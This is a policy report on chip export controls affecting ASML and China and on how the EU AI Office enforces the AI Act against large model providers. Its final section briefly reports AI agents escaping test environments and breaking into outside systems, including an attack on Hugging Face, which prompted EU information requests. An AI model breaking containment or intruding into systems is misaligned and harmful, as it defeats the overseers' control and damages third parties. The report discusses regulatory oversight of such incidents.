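| NXT:1970i or 1980i, for advanced chips | No licence needed | United States | Netherlands |
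| NXT:1970i or 1980i, for older chips | No licence needed | No licence needed | Netherlands |

The last row shows that, as a side effect of the Netherlands taking back licensing, the Dutch requirement is broader than the American one it replaced. BIS had controlled the two older models only when they were for making advanced chips, which ASML understood to mean a limited number of factories. The Dutch rule applies to exports to any country outside the EU, whatever the buyer plans to make.

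The exception returned some discretion to the Dutch government. It depends on whether the machine is on a control list and does not require the government to refuse any particular application, so the government can approve a sale that BIS would have rejected.

But if the Netherlands stopped requiring licences for these models, the American requirement would return. BIS also wrote the exception and can amend it. The regulations contain two later rules that set no minimum for American content and can apply to chipmaking equipment with an American-origin chip inside. BIS decides which exports to exempt from them. The 2024 transfer may have changed few outcomes. ASML called it a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

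### The rules above the Dutch government

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to coordinate controls on arms and on dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Members can change its control lists only by consensus. Each member then writes the changes into its own law and decides its own licence applications. If one member keeps a machine off the common list, others can still control it under their national laws.

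The United States and the Netherlands have both used that freedom. When BIS first imposed controls on chipmaking equipment, in October 2022, companies complained that it should have obtained agreement at Wassenaar first. BIS replied that the security concerns were too urgent for it to wait, and that it was acting in anticipation of a formal agreement. Russia is a member of Wassenaar, so consensus on such controls is unlikely while the war in Ukraine lasts.

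The EU's Dual-Use Regulation has more legal force than Wassenaar because it applies directly in every member state. It contains a common list of goods that need an export licence, which the EU traditionally draws from Wassenaar and three similar arrangements. National authorities issue the licences. Member states may also control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and may apply another member state's national list to their own exporters.

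Member states rarely refuse export licences. They recorded 487 refusals under the regulation in 2024, worth €0.2 billion, against €77.6 billion of authorised trade, according to the European Commission's *Verslag van de Commissie aan het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2026). These figures cover everything from nuclear materials to encryption, so they don't measure how often the Netherlands refuses ASML. But because refusals are rare overall, a law that only requires licences may restrict exports much less than one that also requires officials to deny them.

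In January 2024 the Commission proposed putting goods on the EU list even when the multilateral arrangements had not yet agreed to control them. It argued that without a common European position, member states were exposed to pressure from partners and to retaliation from the countries they restricted. France and Germany objected to giving the Commission a larger role. Bora and Rueda quote the two countries' defence ministers as writing that it "has no role to play" in export controls.

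In September 2025 the Commission updated the EU's export control list, with changes that covered chipmaking equipment, without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement. *EU centralizes export controls, easing pressure on Dutch tech firms* (Van Gerven, 2025) quotes the Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis, who said the Dutch government could now refer anyone who complained about the list to Brussels. It also reports that the EU would take over licensing, which seems to be a mistake. Adding goods to the list changes what needs a licence but does not settle who grants it, and in November 2026 the Dutch government still insisted that export decisions were a national prerogative. The update gives it political cover against foreign governments, but no new legal protection from American rules.

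### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a bill that members of both parties introduced in the House and the Senate in April 2026. It would add a deadline and a required result to the existing American pressure. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would work in these steps:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments identify the equipment and Chinese factories that the law covers. The equipment must include all DUV immersion machines.
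2. Meanwhile, American diplomats ask allied governments to require licences for exports of the equipment to China, and for servicing at the listed factories, and to refuse them as a matter of policy.
3. After 150 days, the departments certify for each ally either that it has complied or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm national security. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that is taking verifiable steps.
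4. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department imposes the controls itself, on machines with any American content at all and also on those with chips presumed to come from American technology.

If the president signed the law in late December 2026, the first deadline would fall in late May 2027, and the extended one in late August.

Servicing includes repairs, training, software updates and remote advice. The countrywide ban exempts existing factories in China owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, so those companies could still buy machines for them.

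An ally could later escape American control by adopting its own rules, as the Netherlands did in 2024. But those rules would need "the same practical effect" as the American ones, which means a policy of refusing licenses. The Dutch government could therefore keep making its own licensing decisions only by giving up most of its freedom to approve exports. If an ally then weakened its rules, the Commerce Department would have to restore the American controls.

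#### The sponsors' reasons

American toolmakers already face stricter rules than their foreign competitors, and the difference is largest for maintenance. ChinaTalk reports that the American companies KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, argues that allied companies fill the gap when American ones cannot sell. The sponsors also argue that the equipment supports China's military modernisation.

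John Moolenaar, a sponsor who chairs the House committee on China, says that China will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions themselves would speed up China's development of competing technology.

#### Latest status

Supporters of the bill want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In early December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed had agreed to include it and the AI Overwatch Act. Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

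As a concession, negotiators replaced the outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies get American permission. BIS could then decide factory by factory whether ASML's engineers may continue this work, and the American government could offer or withhold permission in negotiations with the Netherlands and China.

### What ASML could lose

China's share of ASML's net sales has already fallen from its peak. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) puts the share at 29.1% in 2025 and about 20% in 2026. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) puts the 2025 share at 33% of €32.7 billion. The two 2025 percentages imply that ASML's sales to China were roughly €9.5 billion to €10.8 billion that year.

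Dassen has estimated that a full servicing ban would reduce ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%. Based on 2025 revenue, ASML would lose almost €5 billion in sales. But the usual estimate of its service revenue in China is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, so his figure must include other losses. These probably come from factories that would stop buying machines nobody is allowed to maintain.

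Losing maintenance would probably hurt China sooner than losing access to new machines. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that production would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's support. ChinaTalk is less certain, because many of ASML's engineers in China are local and Chinese factories could hire them. Spare parts would be harder to replace, and China has no adequate substitute for the machines themselves. ChinaTalk therefore thinks that if the machines did stop working, advanced chipmaking in China might not recover for years.

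A ban on nearly all DUV immersion machines would also affect chips that have little to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it needs DUV machines to expand that production. The Dutch case-by-case system could in principle allow a machine for a car-chip factory and refuse one for Huawei's supplier, while a countrywide ban would treat both the same. The servicing controls seem better targeted because they apply to listed factories and companies.

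### What the Netherlands could do

The Dutch government has been unusually direct in opposing the US bill to curb ASML's exports. It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that the government aimed to keep the bill from passing. Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

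If the MATCH Act becomes law anyway, there is a precedent for defying it. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to resume, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk doubts that the Netherlands would go that far now. European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act mainly threatens the sales of particular companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments have also tacitly accepted American jurisdiction when it helped to stop banned machines being smuggled through other countries.

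The EU has a law for such conflicts, the blocking statute of 1996. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws on its list, bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies claim damages. The EU wrote the statute in response to American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and would have to add the MATCH Act to the list for the statute to apply. The statute has a poor record. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French energy company Total abandoned a large Iranian gas project despite the statute.

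Forbidding ASML to comply with American export controls would suit the company even less. It needs American components, and the United States could cut off its supplies, fine it or seize its assets. ASML would have to choose which country's penalties to accept. It already faces a similar choice in China, which has threatened to penalize companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions.

The anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, puts the burden on governments instead. It applies when a foreign state uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt a particular policy. The MATCH Act seems to fit that definition closely, though the United States would answer that it is protecting its own security and technology. The Commission first investigates, normally for up to four months, and the member states then decide by qualified majority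 whether there is coercion. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs or with restrictions on public procurement, services, investment and exports.

The Netherlands could not use this instrument alone. It would need the support of at least 14 other member states, and together they would have to represent at least 65% of the EU's population, including the Netherlands. Some of those states sell far more to the United States than ASML sells to China, and they would share the losses from American retaliation. The procedure could also take longer than the bill's 150 days, although the EU could start it while the controls were still a threat.

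In theory, the EU's most powerful response would be to restrict the sale or maintenance of EUV machines in the United States, since chip factories there have no other supplier. But ASML sells almost nothing within Europe, so it would lose major customers without a home market to replace them. The threat might still be useful in negotiations over which Chinese factories ASML can service, but carrying it out would probably harm the Netherlands more than losing the Chinese sales would.

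## China's response to controls it did not agree to

China is the target of controls on both chips and chipmaking machines, and has no say in either. The Dutch government can at least bargain with Washington over ASML's machines. China's government keeps full legal power over the data centres on its territory, but its companies can no longer fill them with the best chips. China has more ways to respond than most restricted states, including its own chip industry and a dominant position in several minerals that foreign factories need.

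### Which chips China could buy

The United States barred Nvidia's best chips from China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slower versions that met the American limits, and Washington later restricted those too. The best Nvidia data-centre chip that Chinese companies could lawfully import therefore changed several times:

| Period | Chip | What ended or limited the sales |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800, slower versions of the A100 and H100 | New American limits |
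| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20, a weaker chip made for China | An American licence requirement |
| Summer 2025 | H20 again, with American permission | A Chinese order to stop buying |
| January to November 2026 | H200, under licence | Chinese import limits, then a halt by Nvidia |

Allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to China was a large concession by the United States. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers, and independent testers in the United States had to check the chips. The US government also collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed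 through the country. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes this tariff as a 25% cut of the revenue.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Chinese companies can still order weaker products that comply with American rules.

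### Orders not to buy American chips

The Chinese government has twice restricted purchases of chips that the United States had agreed to sell. In August 2025 it told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, citing security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that this left about 700,000 H20s without buyers. In 2026 the government withheld approval for large imports of the H200. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

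The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the H100's release price of $34,000, that many would cost about $20 billion, eight times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. American officials had called the earlier shipments "trivial".

An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so if the figure is right, the stockpile would add roughly 13% to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China can use. Chinese companies want the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier. The government seems to be accepting a shortage now to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers.

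### Domestic chips

Those chipmakers have no trouble finding customers. Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China's AI Chip Boom* (2026) cites a state-backed research academy's finding that demand for AI computing power in China was 417% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while supply grew 128%.

Morgan Stanley estimates that China met 42% of its need for AI chips in 2025 and will meet 70% by the end of the decade, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (2026). A planned data-centre programme worth 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years will take at least 80% of its technology from local suppliers. UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028.

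These percentages can mislead, because the domestic share also rises when imports fall. Domestic output is much smaller than Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed, generously, that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's reported 2026 target for its main chip was about 600,000. Even at the assumed volumes, the chips' total computing power would be 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

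Manufacturing is the main limit. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy EUV machines and struggles to expand. Memory is also scarce. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022. The Hindustan Times article *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of CXMT's output is usable.

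Huawei has brought forward the release of its next training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei chips that year. A competitive V5 would be much better evidence of Huawei's progress than any market share figure, because Chinese developers have so far used domestic chips more for running models than for training them.

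### Controls on minerals

In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements, and that October it announced much broader controls.

The October rules resembled the American controls on foreign-made goods. A foreign company would have needed permission from Beijing to re-export certain products made with Chinese materials, according to O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) puts the threshold for Chinese materials at 0.1% of a product's value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%.

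President Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. Within weeks he and President Xi agreed to a truce in which China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States postponed a tariff increase. The US ban on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China remained. In December the United States gave Nvidia permission to sell the H200 to China, but Nvidia had lobbied for this for months, so it is unclear how much China's mineral controls contributed.

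China has kept the threat in reserve. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October rules to 10 January 2027. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures a week later, after the American rule on remote access. On 24 November the ministry also extended the suspension of the 2024 ban, to 27 January. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that ordinary licence requirements and the ban on supplying American military users stayed in force.

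Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at an American think tank, told Hindustan Times that China would contradict itself if it retaliated for the loss of foreign compute while denying that its developers depended on it. A simpler explanation for China's restraint is that new mineral controls could have ended talks on extending the trade truce, which expires on 10 January.

### Decrees against obeying foreign sanctions

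In April 2026, China issued two decrees that pressure companies rather than governments. Decree 834 lets the authorities investigate foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) warns that a company that ends a contract to comply with foreign sanctions could be investigated and then face limits on its trade or investment in China.

Under Decree 835, the justice ministry can declare that a foreign measure exceeds the foreign state's proper jurisdiction. Nobody may then help enforce the measure, and Chinese companies that it harms can sue anyone who does. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) lists asset freezes and fines among the penalties and notes that both decrees leave key terms undefined.

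China has begun to use these powers, though mostly in other disputes. The justice ministry's first two findings concerned European investigations into subsidies for Chinese companies, according to Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026). In August 2026 China also imposed sanctions on several American companies, including some that check supply chains.

The decrees have not stopped chipmakers from withholding chips from Chinese customers. After the November rule, TSMC and Samsung began to pause shipments to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Chipmakers that rely on American tools have more to fear from losing those tools than from Chinese fines. The decrees may work better on companies that have factories or large sales in China and depend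 little on American technology.

### Rented compute abroad

Chinese developers also rent chips in other countries, which was widely regarded as lawful until the November rule. Epoch AI tracks overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and by ChinaTalk's count, about 94% of the compute at those sites is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia.

The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips will provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* describes the method. The institute adds together Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity, converts them all into H100-equivalents, and divides the cloud capacity by the total. ChinaTalk has made similar estimates:

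| Estimate | Rented compute (H100-equivalents) | Total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | over 0.9 million | 2.8 million | over a third |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | about 6 million | about a fifth |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

(The totals and shares do not all come directly from the sources: the 6 million follows from ChinaTalk's other two figures, as does the 0.9 million.)

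Smuggling is the least visible part of the total, but uncertainty about it has a limited effect on the rented share. The institute attributes about a fifth of China's compute to smuggled chips. Replacing that amount with the low or high end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 or 1.6 million, would change the rented share from 22% to 25% or 19%, respectively. An error in the estimate of rented chips would change the share more. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk expected its total to be correct only within an order of magnitude, partly because little is known about remote access.

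Another problem with the 2027 forecast is that it presumably describes what would happen without the November rule, since the institute published the figures while urging the American government to restrict rentals.

#### Moonshot and Kimi K3

The best-known case concerns Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. That month Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips and was using them in Thailand. He added that it was probably training its models there, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026). Later accounts often state as fact that Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand.

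The Information reported a different arrangement, in which Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers because neither had enough on its own. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, which summarises the report, does not specify where those chips were. Both accounts could be true, but neither establishes how much of the training took place in Thailand.

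The word "acquired" also matters legally, because under the American rule of October 2023 Moonshot needed a licence to buy the servers, even in Thailand, while the law on renting them was much less clear.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese training

Chinese companies report delays. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu, another leading developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but may now need until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute.

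These reports are evidence of a shortage, but they do not show how much of it the November rule caused. The grace period for existing data centres runs until February 2027. American developers were also cutting off distillation, the use of a stronger model's outputs to train another model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects this to affect some Chinese companies sooner than the limits on compute will.

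ChinaTalk estimates that the rule will delay the growth of China's frontier compute by about six months. In its model, each additional 10% of China's rented compute that the rule blocks adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The estimate depends heavily on enforcement, and the delay in Chinese models' capabilities may be shorter than the delay in compute.

The main evidence on the other side is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. The United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, but Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by only seven months on average, and never by more than 14. Distillation and more efficient training may explain part of why the gap is so small. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough chips to match the largest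 American training runs, and that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips with one developer.

Moonshot's experience casts doubt on how easily China can do that. It reportedly had to combine capacity from several providers to train K3, and it stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of the release because it lacked chips to run the model. The controls therefore seem to hinder Chinese developers. The seven-month gap can't be used to measure how much, because nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls. Chinese models might have caught up, or they might have been about as far behind for other reasons.

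### Whether the controls build up Huawei

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that keeping his company out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. Huawei's share of Chinese AI processor sales roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey in June 2026, Chinese technology executives expected to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on local products over the next year, up from 30%.

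The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* replies that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand even at peak production, so American chips would add to China's compute without taking many orders from Huawei. The shortage in 2026 supports this argument in the short term. The argument is less convincing over several years, because a protected market encourages investment in new factories and gives programmers a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. Most large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software for training.

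China's restrictions on American chips make Huang's claim hard to test. The Chinese government kept out H20s and H200s that the United States was willing to let Nvidia sell, so Huawei had a partly protected market even when Washington relaxed its controls. Huang's supporters can answer that China learned from the earlier American bans not to rely on American suppliers. But Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks Huang's campaign to keep China using Nvidia chips alerted the government to the danger of relying on them. The government might have favoured Huawei anyway.

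The controls could both slow training in China now and help Huawei, because a chip shortage guarantees sales for every chip Huawei can make. How long the slowdown lasts depends largely on when SMIC and CXMT can produce enough usable processors and memory, which in turn depends on whether China can keep its foreign chipmaking machines running.

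## The European Union's supervision of large AI models

The European Union's member states and the European Parliament passed the AI Act in 2024, empowering the European Commission, the EU's executive, to supervise large AI models. The member states thus had a say in these rules, whereas China and the Netherlands have no vote on the American rules that affect them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the companies behind these models, test the models itself and fine the companies. But it does not license training runs, and its powers depend largely on whether a company offers its model in the EU.

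### Which models face the strictest rules

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Every provider (the company that develops a model and offers it) must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most providers must also document how they trained and tested their models.

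Providers of models with "systemic risk" have four more duties, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the current law. They must test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the risks the Commission has in mind, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

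A model belongs in this stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities". Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law uses compute as a substitute. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer could reach that total with about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. At the H100's release price, those chips would cost about $109 million. Frontier projects use far more chips, so the threshold also covers models well below the frontier.

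The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, notes that providers allocate compute in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

The European Commission's *Article 52* allows a provider to contest the label by arguing in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument has to be about the model's capabilities. A company might show, for example, that its model performs far worse than others trained with similar compute. The company bears the burden of proof, and the label stays if the Commission is not convinced.

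The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

#### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware have made the threshold outdated. Under Article 97, it must first consult experts from each member state. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. An objection from either one stops the change.

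The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so one government cannot block a new threshold alone. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, when the EU last amended the Act.

### How the Act divides enforcement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, explains that Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission does this through its AI Office. The euro area divides the supervision of banks by size, but the AI Act puts even small general-purpose models under the central authority. The Commission's main powers are:

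| Article | Power over model providers | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| 93 | Require compliance or safety measures; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For safety measures, after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
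| 101 | Fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After a breach of the rules, an ignored request or refused access |

National market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* says they can obtain a system's data sets and source code and impose penalties. They do not have these powers over the general-purpose model on which a system is built. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, the AI Office must, within 30 days, supply the information it considers relevant.

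National authorities may also ask the Commission to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 if necessary and proportionate for their own work, but the Commission can decline. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain directly to the Commission. A panel of independent scientists can also send it a formal alert by majority vote, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

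#### What the Omnibus moved to the centre

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, making the AI Office the only supervisor of two categories of AI systems, as the European Commission's *Article 75* sets out. The first is systems built on a model developed by the same provider or by another company in its corporate group. The second is systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. If OpenAI sells a chatbot based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the chatbot and the model. If a Spanish company builds a recruitment tool on the same model, the Spanish authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model.

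Member states kept several sensitive areas out of this transfer. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

The AI Office can now inspect companies in a member state, and the national authorities must help it. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, it can make companies that break the rules pay for the investigation. Before it bans a system it supervises from a national market, it must notify that country's authority, but it doesn't need the authority's consent. An authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office must answer within four months and may refuse if it gives reasons.

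The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases to December 2027. Member states have therefore lost some of their supervisory role before they had much chance to exercise it.

#### National security

The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, and it excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Because the exclusion depends on the purpose, it also covers a private company that builds such a system for an intelligence service. If the company also sold the system to banks, the Act would apply to it because its purpose would no longer be exclusively national security.

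Governments cannot apply this exclusion without limit. Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, describes it as part of a long dispute between member states, which claim national security as their own responsibility, and the EU's Court of Justice, which sets conditions on that claim.

### The first months of enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only engage informally with providers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. It held technical discussions with them about how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* still describes such discussions as the preferred first step.

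Two incidents in the last weeks of that year made the new powers look more urgent. In mid-July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

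The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he may have seen some of the requests before the Commission made them public. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but a company that ignores one may be fined.

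The Commission sent AI companies two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and the other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the first set went to about ten companies and the second to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the second set alone, but that seems to be the total for both. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission can therefore question developers whose chips and staff are outside the EU.

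In September the Commission was also preparing secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Since October the 60-member scientific panel, which took office in June, has contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission has not announced any fine or market restriction under the model rules.

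#### Staff in Brussels and in the capitals

The AI Office is small for this task. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The whole office has 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but the new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

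Many member states are less prepared. They had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, found that the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 by March 2026. A copy of the list from that spring marks three of the eight as awaiting final adoption and has no entry for France, Germany or the Netherlands. Some of the missing states may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities. Even so, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes part of the unexpectedly heavy burden on companies to delays in setting up national governance.

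### Whether the Act governs training

The Act does not require a licence for training runs or limit their size. It applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before releasing them on the market.

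The location of the chips therefore matters much less than the location of the customers. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells it in Sweden has to follow the Act's rules. If it trains the model in Sweden and sells it only in the United States, the rules probably do not apply. The Future of Life Institute thinks the Act could still cover the model's developer if an American customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, but nobody has tested this interpretation.

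Some duties nevertheless cover training. The notification can be due while the training run is still under way, and the risk assessment has to cover risks from the model's development as well as its use. A provider planning a European release therefore has to prepare for supervision long before it. The Commission can ask how the provider trained the model and what went wrong during training.

A very capable model that a company trains and keeps for its own research is harder to classify. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This could mean that such a model is covered even if it never leaves the company. It could also apply only to models already within the Act's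 scope, since a recital cannot extend the articles. The second reading seems legally safer, but it would leave a serious gap, because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, a practical question raised by the summer's incidents. If a model was already on the European market, the Commission has a clear basis for asking about its behaviour in tests. If it was an unreleased prototype, the company could argue that the research exemption applied until release. The Commission could reply that the escape revealed weak security at a provider whose other models are on the market.

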